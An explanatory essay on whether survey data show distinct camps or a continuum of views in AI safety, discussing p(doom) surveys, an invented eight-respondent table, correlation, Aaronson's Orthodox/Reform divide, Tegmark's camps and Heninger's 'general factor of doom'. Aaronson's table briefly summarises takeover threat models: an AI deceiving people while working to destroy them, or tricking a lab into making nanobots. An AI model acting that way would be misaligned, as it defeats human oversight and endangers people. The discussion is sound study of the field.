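# Whether survey data show discrete factions or a continuum of views in AI safety

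## What factions and continua look like in survey answers

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. People in the field disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, how soon they might come and how to prevent them. Commentators often sort these people into factions, which are groups whose members hold similar views that set them apart from everyone else. But people can differ widely without forming separate groups. Heights, for example, vary a great deal, but people don't divide into a tall group and a short group because most are somewhere in the middle. The question is whether people in AI safety fall into separate groups or spread along a continuum, with most of them in between.

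Survey researchers have mostly asked about three things. One is timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. These forecasts depend heavily on the level stated. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They also asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, which sounds like nearly the same question, but the combined forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

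Another is p(doom), the probability that a person puts on AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Its wording also varies. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) asked how likely it is that the future will be worth "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. One respondent answered 50%, but added that the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. A survey that recorded only the number would have made this person look fairly pessimistic or fairly optimistic, depending on how they read the question.

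The third is strategy, meaning whether to pause AI development, focus on technical research, or regulate. The technology company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, and reported the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024). Roughly two-thirds of the researchers surveyed seemed to favour pausing or slowing AI development.

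The labels "doomer" and "prosaic" come up constantly in this debate. "Doomer" is an informal and often hostile word for someone who thinks catastrophe from AI is likely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gives it as an example of the name-calling in an increasingly tribal online argument. "Prosaic" alignment is safety work that assumes advanced AI will be built with methods much like today's, and AE Studio's examples include fine-tuning models and eliminating deception in them. Both labels can fit the same person, since someone who fine-tunes models for a living can also put the chance of catastrophe from AI at 60%.

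### Eight invented respondents

Suppose eight people answer three questions: how many years until AI matches humans, what their p(doom) is, and how strongly they support a pause, from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). The table below gives three invented sets of answers. Each cell lists one person's answers in that order.

| Respondent | Two groups | One line | No pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 years, 10%, 2 | 18 years, 10%, 2 | 12 years, 10%, 8 |
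| B | 16 years, 10%, 3 | 16 years, 20%, 3 | 16 years, 20%, 2 |
| C | 18 years, 20%, 3 | 14 years, 30%, 4 | 14 years, 30%, 6 |
| D | 16 years, 20%, 2 | 12 years, 40%, 5 | 6 years, 40%, 4 |
| E | 8 years, 60%, 7 | 12 years, 40%, 5 | 8 years, 40%, 5 |
| F | 6 years, 60%, 8 | 10 years, 50%, 6 | 10 years, 50%, 3 |
| G | 8 years, 70%, 8 | 8 years, 60%, 7 | 18 years, 60%, 5 |
| H | 6 years, 70%, 7 | 6 years, 70%, 8 | 12 years, 70%, 7 |
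| **Average** | **12 years, 40%, 5** | **12 years, 40%, 5** | **12 years, 40%, 5** |

All three situations have the same averages and the same medians. But under "Two groups" everybody is at least 20 percentage points away from the average p(doom), while under "One line" two of the eight people hold exactly the average view on everything. A survey report that gives only averages therefore cannot show whether there are factions.

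Plotting the answers helps somewhat. Under "Two groups", the p(doom) answers cluster at 10–20% and 60–70% with none in between, so the distribution is bimodal, meaning it has two peaks separated by a dip. Under "One line", the answers peak at 40% and become less common on both sides. In a real survey, Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity. Of those who answered, 4.8% chose "much slower", 29.9% "somewhat slower", 26.9% the current speed, 22.8% "somewhat faster" and 15.6% "much faster". These answers vary widely but have one peak and no dip. However, this is only one question on a coarse five-step scale, and groups may be visible only when several answers are considered together.

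A plot of one question at a time fails altogether for the other two columns. "One line" and "No pattern" contain exactly the same answers to each question, handed out to different people. To tell them apart one has to ask whether the answers go together, and the usual measure of that is the correlation, written r. For two questions with answers x and y, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, it is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

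To calculate the correlation between two questions, researchers multiply each person's distance above or below the average on one question by their distance on the other, add up the products over all respondents, and scale the total to fall between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means that the answers fall exactly on a rising straight line, −1 means that they fall exactly on a descending one, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation.

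Under "No pattern", r is 0 for every pair of questions, so knowing a respondent's p(doom) does not help predict that person's timeline or view of a pause. Under "One line", r is 1 between p(doom) and support for a pause, and −1 between p(doom) and the number of years. Under "Two groups", r between p(doom) and support for a pause is 500 divided by 520, or 0.96. The other two correlations are equally strong but negative, since more years go with less worry.

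So a strong correlation rules out "No pattern" but does almost nothing to distinguish "Two groups" from "One line". The gap between 0.96 and 1 would disappear in real answers, because people misread questions, round their answers and are affected by mood. The two patterns do differ within each half of the table. Among respondents A to D under "Two groups", the correlation between any two questions is exactly 0, so once we know a person's group, knowing one answer doesn't help predict another. Under "One line", the correlations among the same four respondents are still 1. Formal tests for telling groups from a continuum use such differences, though with far more than eight respondents.

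"One line" also shows what statisticians mean by a factor, an unobserved scale that they infer from the correlations among many answers. Suppose each person has a single number k, from 0 for A to 6 for H. The timeline is then 18 − 2k years, p(doom) is 10 + 10k percent, and support for a pause is 2 + k. Nobody answered a question about k, but these formulas reproduce all 24 answers. In real data the fit is much looser, and the name that an analyst gives to the scale ("pessimism", say) is the analyst's interpretation rather than a result of the calculation.

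The word "cluster" can refer to people or to beliefs. A cluster of people is a set of respondents who answer alike and differently from the rest, as A to D do under "Two groups". A belief cluster is a set of survey statements whose answers are correlated, which leaves open how the people are arranged. Timelines, p(doom) and the pause form a belief cluster under both "Two groups" and "One line", even though "One line" has no clusters of people. Field, for example, describes two perspectives among AI experts as clusters of strongly correlated beliefs. One would expect such correlations whether the experts formed two groups or were spread along a line.

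### Three positions, and mixtures of them

The published arguments come down to three positions, which match the three columns fairly closely:

- The field contains distinct camps, with few people between them.
- A single scale of pessimism underlies most answers, and people differ by degree in where they sit on it.
- People combine views from supposedly opposed camps, so that one answer is a poor guide to the next.

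Survey answers can also mix these patterns. Correlations can be moderate, which puts a population somewhere between "One line" and "No pattern". People might be spread evenly in their forecasts but split into blocs over a pause. Or there may be a continuum with a small separate group at one end. Bensinger's survey of people working on long-term AI risk shows how hard that last case is to recognise. The median answer to his question about AI systems not doing what their deployers intended was 30%, and individual answers ran from 2% to 96%. With 44 respondents, it is impossible to tell by eye whether a few very high answers are the tail of a continuum or a small faction.

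### Who answers the surveys

It also matters who was surveyed. *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, separately lists six surveys of AI experts and only two of specialists in AI safety and governance. Readers of community forums are another population.

Surveys of safety researchers tend to be small. Bensinger got 44 replies from about 117 people at organisations such as OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he worked. The other survey of specialists on AI Impacts' list drew 75 replies from 135 researchers, but it aimed to find out which catastrophe scenarios they thought most likely, so it produced no overall p(doom). AE Studio's survey included about 125 alignment researchers.

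Machine-learning researchers in general are much easier to survey in large numbers, because they publish at known conferences. Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading venues, and 2,778 people, or 15%, replied in autumn 2023. The 1,321 who were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Another group answered a version about human inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. A mean three times the median indicates a long tail of high answers, but it is not evidence of a second peak.

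A later round of the same series began in December 2024 and was published in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the analysis covered 1,580 researchers, whose median answer had risen to 10% and whose mean was 18.3%. The survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the team uses to find participants. This gap matters here because a good deal of safety research takes place inside those companies.

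Forum readers are the most loosely defined population. LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, has polled its users repeatedly since 2009, and its *Surveys* index page lists results posted as recently as March 2025. Some of these readers do safety research, but many do not. AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers also drew on forum readers, since it recruited virtually all of its respondents by posting on LessWrong and on the forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. It kept these researchers separate from the roughly 250 effective altruists who took a parallel survey. Other samples mix populations by design. The panel behind Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and people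 with a strong forecasting record.

Different populations can give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard that answered an adapted version of the extinction question. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among machine-learning researchers. The paper attributes the difference largely to who chose to attend, along with changes in wording and answer format and the more than two years between the surveys. Groups also differed within a single survey. Field asked people to rate their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated. Safety researchers, 9% of the sample, averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

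None of these gaps is a split within AI safety. If A to D in the "Two groups" column are academics and E to H are safety researchers, the pooled answers are clearly bimodal. But the four safety researchers all put p(doom) at 60% or 70%, all rate their support for a pause at 7 or 8, and show no correlation between any two of their answers. The pooled plot would therefore show a difference between safety researchers and academics, not factions among safety researchers.

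Distinct factions can just as easily look like a continuum if the members of one camp rarely open the invitation or never receive it. Bensinger warned that people's views may have influenced whether they responded, and he checked whether his own colleagues at MIRI had been more likely to reply. MIRI staff were about 15% of the people he wrote to and about 19% of the respondents who named an employer. Only five of those 27 respondents worked at MIRI, so two replies more or fewer would have changed the comparison noticeably.

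## The case that the field divides into distinct camps

Apart from Field's report of two worldviews among 111 AI experts, the case for distinct camps rests mostly on how people in AI safety describe one another. Proponents would argue roughly that a person's expectations about advanced AI largely determine which research seems useful to them, whether they think governments can help, and whether they want anyone to build it at all. In their view, people who agree on these questions then join the same organisations, take money from the same funders and argue on the same forums, which makes them still more alike and leaves few people in between.

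In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on risks from AI, divides the community into two camps. He says Camp A thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is inevitable, so its members want their own company or country to build it first and safely. Camp B thinks nobody should be racing to build it. According to Tegmark, the camps also tend to differ on policy, with Camp A favouring voluntary commitments by companies and Camp B favouring binding safety standards like those for medicines.

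Tegmark's evidence is two public statements. People from both camps, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 he invited the head of every leading US AI company to sign a statement against building superintelligence under present conditions, and none did.

Signatures are better evidence than impressions, but people can only sign a petition or not, so it splits any spread of opinion into two groups. Some people who didn't sign agreed with much of the text. One commenter on the essay had signed the 2023 statement and would happily have signed the first clause of the new one, but objected to making the decision depend on public support. Tegmark mentions an employee of a top AI company who wanted to sign but feared the professional consequences.

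### Where the labels came from

"Prosaic" originally described a kind of AI rather than a kind of person. In November 2016 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano used the term "prosaic AGI" for artificial general intelligence (AGI) built without fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. AGI is a loose term for AI that can do roughly what people can do. Christiano put the chance of prosaic AGI at only "more than 10%", but he argued that it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research, for three reasons. Researchers could start at once because the relevant methods already existed. If powerful AI came soon, leaving little time to prepare, it would more likely be prosaic. And even if developers did need new ideas, their AI would probably share important features with prosaic AGI.

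AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?* gives a stronger definition, under which prosaic researchers assume that today's techniques would produce AGI if scaled up far enough. On Christiano's reasoning, a person can work on prosaic alignment while thinking that prosaic AGI will probably never arrive. The choice of definition therefore affects what readers can infer about people's opinions from their job descriptions.

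The label doesn't imply optimism either. In 2016, Christiano thought that if prosaic AGI turned up the next day, things would probably be all right, but the chance of really bad outcomes would be unreasonably high. He sounded much more worried in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), which quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government.

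The word "doomer" is older than the AI debate. By 2008 people were using it on internet forums about peak oil, the point after which world oil production would decline permanently, and it later spread to pessimists about the climate and other global problems. In AI, according to TechTarget, it is more often an insult than a name people choose for themselves. Lovely writes in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*, the Slovenian translation of an article for MIT Technology Review, that many of the people called doomers would rather be known as advocates of AI safety.

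Insiders also use the word "doomer". In a LessWrong discussion of the term, one participant reported that people at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, and at nearby offices in Berkeley often used it without meaning to insult anyone, because they wanted a name for a real cluster of views. Another said "AI pessimist" was not an adequate substitute because it covered only one of several beliefs he associated with MIRI and LessWrong, and he often wanted to refer to all of them at once. This is modest evidence for the camp view, since people rarely need a word for a set of beliefs unless they often encounter those beliefs together.

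People don't agree on what "doomer" means. One person who started a discussion of the term had taken it to mean someone with a p(doom) above about 80%, then asked a few people at a party and got several other definitions. The broadest definition covers anyone who thinks extinction from AI is plausible enough to be worth preventing, which many heads of AI companies say they believe. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, an article in a partisan newsletter, applies the label to the campaign by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development. Tegmark puts Amodei in the camp that wants to race. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* labels the other side "deniers" in its headline. A survey would need to define any of these labels before using it as a category.

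### Orthodox and Reform

The most detailed account of two camps dates from November 2022, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson was about halfway through a year of safety work at OpenAI. Aaronson, in *Reform AI Alignment*, took up the common jibe that AI alignment is a religion. If so, he replied, it was now large enough to have branches, and he named two of them after branches of Judaism. Orthodox AI-riskers follow Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known figure at MIRI. Reform AI-riskers, among whom he counted himself, included "a large fraction" of the safety researchers in universities and companies, as far as he could tell. He offered eight differences in doctrine:

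| Subject | Orthodox view | Reform view |
|---|---|---|
| What decides humanity's fate | A few elite engineers, over the next decade or two. Other events matter only if they affect those engineers. | AI is one of several connected risks. An invasion of Taiwan, for instance, might change who gets advanced chips. |
| Public outreach | It has limited value, because most people can't understand the problem. | Winning broad public support is close to a moral duty. |
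| Main threat | An AI with its own goals deceives people while it works to destroy them. | People using AI as a weapon are at least as worrying, and will be dangerous much sooner. |
| Research on existing AI systems | It is of limited interest, since these systems pose trivial dangers by comparison. | It is one of the only ways to find out which safety ideas are promising. |
| Speed of the danger | An AI may go from seemingly harmless to plotting to kill everyone within hours or days ("FOOM"). | Informed people see the disaster coming decades ahead but can't organise to prevent it. |
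| "Pivotal acts", drastic steps to stop anyone ever building a misaligned AI | They are a frequent topic. One example is using a safe AI to impose worldwide surveillance. | Such an act might cause the very calamity it was meant to prevent. |
| Mainstream science | Its norms are too slow for the emergency, so researchers should reject them. | Safety researchers need mainstream scientists on board. |
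| Power of pure intelligence | A superintelligence could work out unaided how to take over, perhaps by tricking a laboratory into making nanobots. | It would also need electricity, physical equipment and probably human allies. |

One reader suggested that the camps also differ on p(doom), with Reform estimates of extinction from AI typically at 10–40% and Orthodox ones much higher. Aaronson put the chance of human extinction from any cause in the next century at one in six or more, and expected AI to play some part if it happened. All of this is the impression of one well-placed observer, who had not surveyed researchers on the eight points.

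### Why the views might come as a package

Most of the eight differences would follow from a single disagreement about how fast AI will become powerful. If an AI goes from harmless to overwhelmingly powerful in a few days, its designers get no second attempt. Experiments on weaker systems reveal little about the one that matters, and public campaigns and peer-reviewed papers come too late to help. The outcome then depends on a handful of engineers, plus perhaps somebody willing to carry out a pivotal act. If the change takes decades, people will misuse weaker systems before any AI can act alone, researchers will learn from the failures, and elections, laws and wars will have time to influence the result.

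A commenter on Aaronson's post argued that everything distinctive in Yudkowsky's position depends on the claims that AGI will probably arrive through FOOM and that a failure of alignment would by default mean rapid and total extinction. Without those claims, the commenter wrote, AI would be one of many new technologies whose risks engineers handle by trial and error.

Expectations about methods could tie views together in the same way. If AGI will be a larger version of today's models, a safety technique's failure on those models is a useful warning, and its success makes it at least a candidate for use on AGI. Someone who expects AGI to come from an undiscovered method has much less reason to care about either result. In 2016 Christiano described researchers, especially at MIRI, who thought that aligning prosaic AGI (AGI built with existing methods) was probably infeasible and that safety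 required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. He disagreed, but said that if they were right, researchers would be unable to catch up quickly once such an AI existed, so preventing a catastrophe would depend on coordination. A technical opinion about alignment can therefore lead to support for a halt.

These arguments are good reasons to expect correlated answers, but much weaker reasons to expect a gap between two groups. A takeoff could last hours, months, years or decades, and if people's forecasts are spread over that range, the opinions that depend on them will be spread out too. Camps will form only if the forecasts cluster, or if something besides the arguments pushes people to one side.

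The beliefs in the package are also less tightly linked than the logic suggests. The 2022 list includes doubts about public outreach among the Orthodox views. A few months later, Yudkowsky wrote a widely read opinion piece for TIME that called for shutting down advanced AI development altogether, and he later addressed the general public in a book. He had found a use for outreach while still expecting doom.

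### The groups that insiders name

People may group together for reasons besides the arguments. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* defines a tribe partly by shared assumptions about AI and partly by camaraderie and shared infrastructure, such as annual events, funders and online forums. It describes two networks within AI safety, one formed around Yudkowsky and LessWrong and the other around effective altruism and Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has spent more than $530 million on risks from advanced AI since making them an official focus in 2016.

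The two networks have quarrelled for years, most visibly over Anthropic, a company that says it takes the dangers of AI seriously while building some of the most powerful models. Some people around Yudkowsky consider this hypocritical. Others around Open Philanthropy see Anthropic as a cautious developer that may help avert disaster, because they think only a leading company can test safety methods on the newest models, press competitors to follow and warn governments in time. Justen discloses that he works for a journalism centre funded by Coefficient Giving, so he is not a distant observer. He also warns that opinions vary a lot within each tribe and that someone's rough affiliation is not enough to determine their exact beliefs.

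A finer division appeared in the comments on a survey of AI safety leaders, which the organisers of a summit on existential risk carried out in February 2026. One commenter complained that the guest list favoured an "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" cluster. EA is effective altruism, and the other two names refer to offices where people from the movement work, in Berkeley and Oxford. The commenter guessed that this cluster accounted for about 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another commenter listed five more:

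- the MIRI cluster
- the Pause AI cluster, named after a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development
- the academic machine-learning cluster
- the Anthropic cluster
- a loosely defined cluster concerned with how many AI systems interact and with the social and political side of safety, in which this commenter placed both of them.

Five of the six groups are named after organisations, buildings or a profession. That makes their members easy to find but doesn't show that they think alike. The commenter who drew up the longer list thought people at Anthropic were more positive about racing than the effective altruists were, but that there was not necessarily a coherent worldview behind this.

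If the complaint about the guest list was right, it also limits what the survey can show about camps. Fifty-nine people allowed the organisers to publish their answers. If most of them belonged to the same cluster out of six, their answers could form a single peak even if the field as a whole had several.

### Sorting 740 Twitter accounts

A software entrepreneur's project, done during a fellowship on AI and human reasoning, comes closest to measuring camps from public statements. He began with about 50 Twitter accounts that he considered good sources on AI, then used data on who followed whom to find other accounts with authority in the same network. He excluded organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers, and had an AI model check that the remaining accounts discussed AI. He then collected up to 1,000 recent tweets from each of the top 740 or so accounts, about 400,000 in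 all, with none from before March 2023. An AI model summarised each person's views on AI, and he grouped the accounts by these summaries.

He ended up with five "worldview clusters":

| Cluster | Core belief |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | The risks are catastrophic but manageable with the right institutions and technical safeguards. |
| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default, so governments should agree on an immediate moratorium. |
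| Frontier Capability Maximizers | Developers should keep scaling up AI and solve safety problems along the way. |
| Open Source Democratizers | Open models are safer than power concentrated in a few companies. |
| Paradigm Skeptics | Today's language models won't lead to AGI, and their present harms deserve more attention. |

Only the first two clusters clearly describe people who work on preventing an AI catastrophe, and they resemble the familiar camps of pragmatists and doomers. The other three belong to the wider debate about AI. Much of the separation among the five groups may therefore be between the safety field and its critics, like the gap between safety researchers and academics in Field's survey.

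The procedure also differs from a survey in ways that could exaggerate the camps. Survey respondents all answer the same questions, whether or not the topics interest them. Twitter users post about what interests them or pleases their followers, so someone who agrees with the pragmatists on institutions and with the doomers on a moratorium might tweet only about the moratorium. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* argues that only two opinions are getting through in public: that AI has a good chance of killing everyone, and that such warnings are marketing. If moderate views attract less attention, the people who hold them will also be harder to find by starting from popular accounts and following the links.

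The AI-written summaries can also hide the extent to which people mix views, because a model that condenses hundreds of tweets into a short worldview has to leave out most of the opinions that don't fit. The summaries probably contain errors too, since in a companion analysis of posts on two other social networks, the model sometimes took a joke or a sarcastic remark for the opposite of what the writer meant. And grouping procedures generally produce groups whether or not there are gaps in the data. The eight invented respondents under "One line" form a perfect continuum, but one could still sort them into an optimistic half and a pessimistic half and give each half a name.

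### Readers who tried the labels on

Aaronson's list was more useful than most talk of camps because readers could check their own views against it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied at length from the Orthodox side. He called the first four points in the table somewhat biased but basically right, and argued that the Orthodox were correct about them. He called the last four unfair mischaracterisations. He said that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of takeoffs as long as six months, and that the Orthodox also worried that a pivotal act might backfire, but thought that otherwise someone would build a misaligned AGI. He added that they would love to have mainstream scientists on board but doubted it would happen fast enough. They also accepted that an AI would need electricity and equipment, he said, but thought a clever one could get them by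 persuasion or hacking.

Aaronson regarded these corrections as quibbles and was pleased that he and Kokotajlo agreed on the broad outline of the divide. Their agreement is some evidence for the divide, since they came from opposite sides of it. But several of their differences became matters of degree when they put numbers on them. Kokotajlo thought people would be able to destroy the world with AI perhaps a year before AI could do it alone, whereas Aaronson guessed decades. Kokotajlo had been predicting a takeoff of a few months to a few years. Aaronson proposed to call anything up to one year FOOM, anything over ten years not FOOM, and the rest indeterminate, so part of Kokotajlo's range was indeterminate. Aaronson also placed Christiano somewhere between himself and the Orthodox on how far safety researchers should follow the norms of mainstream science.

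Other readers counted up their own answers. One, Ilio, sided with Reform on five points and with the Orthodox on two (public outreach and mainstream science), and took neither side on research into existing systems. A reader on the effective altruism forum agreed with six statements on one side and two on the other. If the field were divided into two tight camps, one would expect most scores to be eight to nil or seven to one.

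Still, two volunteers prove very little. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the eight points would get at least six on the same side 29% of the time, so a score of six to two could reflect a strong leaning or no pattern at all. We would need a few hundred scores, from people who hadn't selected themselves by commenting on a blog, to see whether they cluster at the two ends or in the middle.

Another commenter agreed that people who think doom much more likely than not form something like a cluster, but said that the views Aaronson listed split the clusters instead of separating them. For example, many people who don't expect doom are wary of public advocacy. The difference between Aaronson's division and Tegmark's supports this criticism, because experienced insiders should have found the same gap if the field had an obvious one. Aaronson divides people mainly by how they think AI would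 go wrong and Tegmark by whether they want to race, and somebody who expects a slow disaster can easily oppose racing.

The reader who scored six to two later partly defended the idea. Views on different questions do correlate, often for sensible reasons, so dividing opinions into two clusters can capture something real. Aaronson's Orthodox and Reform would probably fall near the centres of these clusters. But the clusters would be very broad, and few people would hold every view on either side. Such clusters are hard to distinguish from a continuum with slightly fewer people in the middle, and the reader suspected that even this structure might be weak.

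The same reader worried that once everyone has heard of two standard positions, people may drift towards whichever is closer because it comes to mind first, and stop considering combinations that nobody has named. In *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, a LessWrong thread, one participant found the framing new and worthwhile, while another called it purely harmful and said it would only create in-groups and out-groups. Tegmark's essay met the same reaction three years later. One commenter thought Tegmark had found a real division but didn't want to strengthen it by asking people which side they were on, and *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, written in reply, calls his framing counterproductive and proposes another. If people do drift this way, later surveys should find more separation than earlier ones, and the camps would exist partly because people wrote about them.

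### Social camps and camps of opinion

Much of this dispute comes from using "camp" both for people who share employers, friends, funders and meeting places and for clusters of people who give similar answers. Only the second kind would show up as a gap in survey data.

Social camps can exist without much difference in opinion. Justen notes that the Yudkowsky and Open Philanthropy networks at least ostensibly agree that powerful AI will probably be a big deal, arrive within the next decade and end badly. Their members might give similar answers to a questionnaire on timelines and p(doom), even though they attack one another online and disagree bitterly about Anthropic.

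People who socialise together can also hold different views on AI safety. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one place that might make views more uniform, an event space in Berkeley popular with people worried about human extinction from AI, where a fellowship was training content creators to spread the message. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports on a picnic for the local AI scene, attended by a couple of dozen people from start-ups, large technology companies, research nonprofits and activist groups. Three guests sitting on the same blanket held different views. One considered safety an engineering problem, though she also supported international cooperation to slow the race. A protest organiser disagreed strongly and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development. The third, who had turned down a job at Amazon for a safety fellowship at a third of the pay, wanted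 heavy regulation and legal liability for AI companies, which the reporter placed somewhere in between. These are only three people, and a reporter looking for contrast picked them.

People at different organisations can also hold similar opinions. Mother Jones quoted Christiano's warning alongside equally alarmed ones from Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, and Ajeya Cotra, who works at the research group METR. In 2022 Kokotajlo defended the Orthodox and Aaronson placed Christiano partway towards Reform. By late 2026 Kokotajlo and Christiano were both warning of danger within months or about a year. The magazine chose these quotations because they were alarming, so they don't show how common such views are. The three also belong to connected social circles, since Cotra and Christiano are married and Mother Jones describes the whole community as a small world.

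Social camps have consequences whatever their members believe. One commenter on Tegmark's essay insisted on treating Camp A as a unit because it attracts and directs money, hires people and builds organisations more or less as one, even if some members privately disagree with its line. The person who reposted the essay on the effective altruism forum, under the same title, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, concluded with dismay that the vast majority of that movement's money and power was in Camp A. Neither gave figures. Grant records and staff lists could test claims about who controls grants and jobs, but a survey of p(doom) could not.

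Strong social camps may eventually produce camps of opinion, because people tend to adopt the beliefs of those around them and seek out colleagues who already agree. If that has happened in AI safety, a researcher's employer or main funder should predict their survey answers well, and researchers should either rarely move between groups or change their minds when they do. Bensinger's survey recorded some employers, but it had only five identifiable respondents from MIRI, far too few to tell whether MIRI's staff were a separate group or merely the more pessimistic end of a range.

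## The case that one scale of pessimism underlies the answers

People called doomers might all be at the pessimistic end of a range rather than in a separate camp. In the AI Impacts essay *Against a General Factor of Doom*, Heninger (2022) suggested that many people may answer separate questions about AI based on one overall sense of pessimism, and argued that they shouldn't.

The idea came from a survey in which Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger asked climate negotiators and scientists about geoengineering, which means deliberately intervening in the climate, for instance by scattering sunlight to cool the planet. They received answers from 723 people in 153 countries, according to Future Earth's *How do climate experts think about geoengineering?* (2019). Experts who feared severe damage and had lost faith in current efforts to cut emissions were less supportive of geoengineering. Dannenberg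 explains in *The future of geoengineering* that she and Zitzelsberger had expected these experts to be more open to it, since it offers another option.

Heninger guessed that each expert first settled on a p(doom) for climate change, or a vaguer feeling of "doominess", and then used it to answer everything else. It might come from thinking about one particular question or just from temperament. A doomy expert would therefore expect heavy damage, expect emission cuts to fail, and think poorly of geoengineering. Heninger called this feeling a general factor of doom. He thought people should instead answer the specific questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate p(doom). That takes more effort, so he wouldn't be surprised if few people did it.

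The climate survey also had a result that Heninger's essay doesn't mention and that fits this guess badly. Experts who expected large damage in their own country were more open to geoengineering than those who were less worried. If pessimism about the climate carried over from one answer to the next, pessimism about one's own country should have lowered support too.

To test his guess, Heninger proposed asking climate experts several questions that all bear on doom but require largely unrelated knowledge. His examples were how much 1°C of warming would weaken the Asian monsoon, how many people a 50 cm rise in sea level would displace, how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040, and how plants would grow if particles in the upper atmosphere scattered 2% of incoming sunlight. If the answers were all correlated anyway, a general sense of doom would be a good explanation.

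### Nine questions about AI

Heninger wondered whether the same thing was happening in AI alignment, and drew up nine questions. The table adds a short name for each question and the answer a pessimist would give.

| Topic | Question | Pessimistic answer |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | How long will it be until someone develops AGI? | Not long |
| Takeoff | How hard (that is, how sudden) a takeoff will follow? | Very sudden |
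| Fragility of values | How fragile are good values? Are two similar ethical systems similarly good? | Small differences can be disastrous |
| Teaching values | How hard is it for people to teach a value system to an AI? | Very hard |
| Corrigibility | How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off? | Very hard |
| Warnings | Should we expect simple alignment failures before catastrophic ones? | No |
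| Extinction | How likely is human extinction if nobody solves the alignment problem? | Very likely |
| Designing governance | How hard is it to design a good way of governing research that makes AI more capable? | Very hard |
| Enforcing governance | How hard is it to implement and enforce it? | Very hard |

The nine questions form 36 pairs. Heninger accepted that some of these pairs should be correlated, and he expected people to disagree about which. Someone might sort the questions into "AGI is simple" and "aligning things is hard", and expect correlations within each set but not between them. A correlation across the whole list would surprise him. If we score every answer so that a higher number is more pessimistic, his hypothesis predicts positive correlations between nearly all pairs, including questions with no obvious connection, so one or two strong correlations would not be enough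 to support it.

He compared this to the halo effect, in which one good impression of a person or brand makes people think well of everything else about them. He didn't think doomy people were merely emotional, since they have detailed arguments and describe plausible futures. But he complained that these futures are so often either bad or fine in every respect, whereas real crises had surprised him by being mixed. In the pandemic, scientists did better than he would have predicted, designing a good vaccine in only two days, while public health agencies did worse, letting politics override their reasoning about probabilities.

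### Three pairs and a graph

Heninger had no survey of safety researchers. His belief that many people's answers were correlated was, he said, a vague impression without good evidence behind it. He did look at AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), which covered machine-learning researchers, and compared three pairs of answers:

- the chance that technological progress becomes ten times faster within two years of human-level AI, and the year by which the respondent thought human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving
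- the chance of AI vastly smarter than humans within two years of human-level AI, and the chance of human-level AI within 20 years
- the chance that humans lose control of AI and go extinct, and the chance of human-level AI within 10 years.

None of the pairs looked correlated to him, though he gave no figures. He wasn't sure whether this meant the researchers were using several detailed models of the future or didn't have even a simple one. He also thought the survey was probably irrelevant to safety researchers.

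The survey had 738 respondents, but far fewer would have answered both questions in any one pair. Each person received a random subset of the questions, and some didn't finish. The timeline question came in two forms, one asking for the probability of human-level AI by a given year and the other for the year at which a given probability would be reached. Only some respondents got the question about losing control. If 40 people answered both questions in a pair, chance would often produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, and somebody glancing at a plot could easily miss a real correlation of 0.3.

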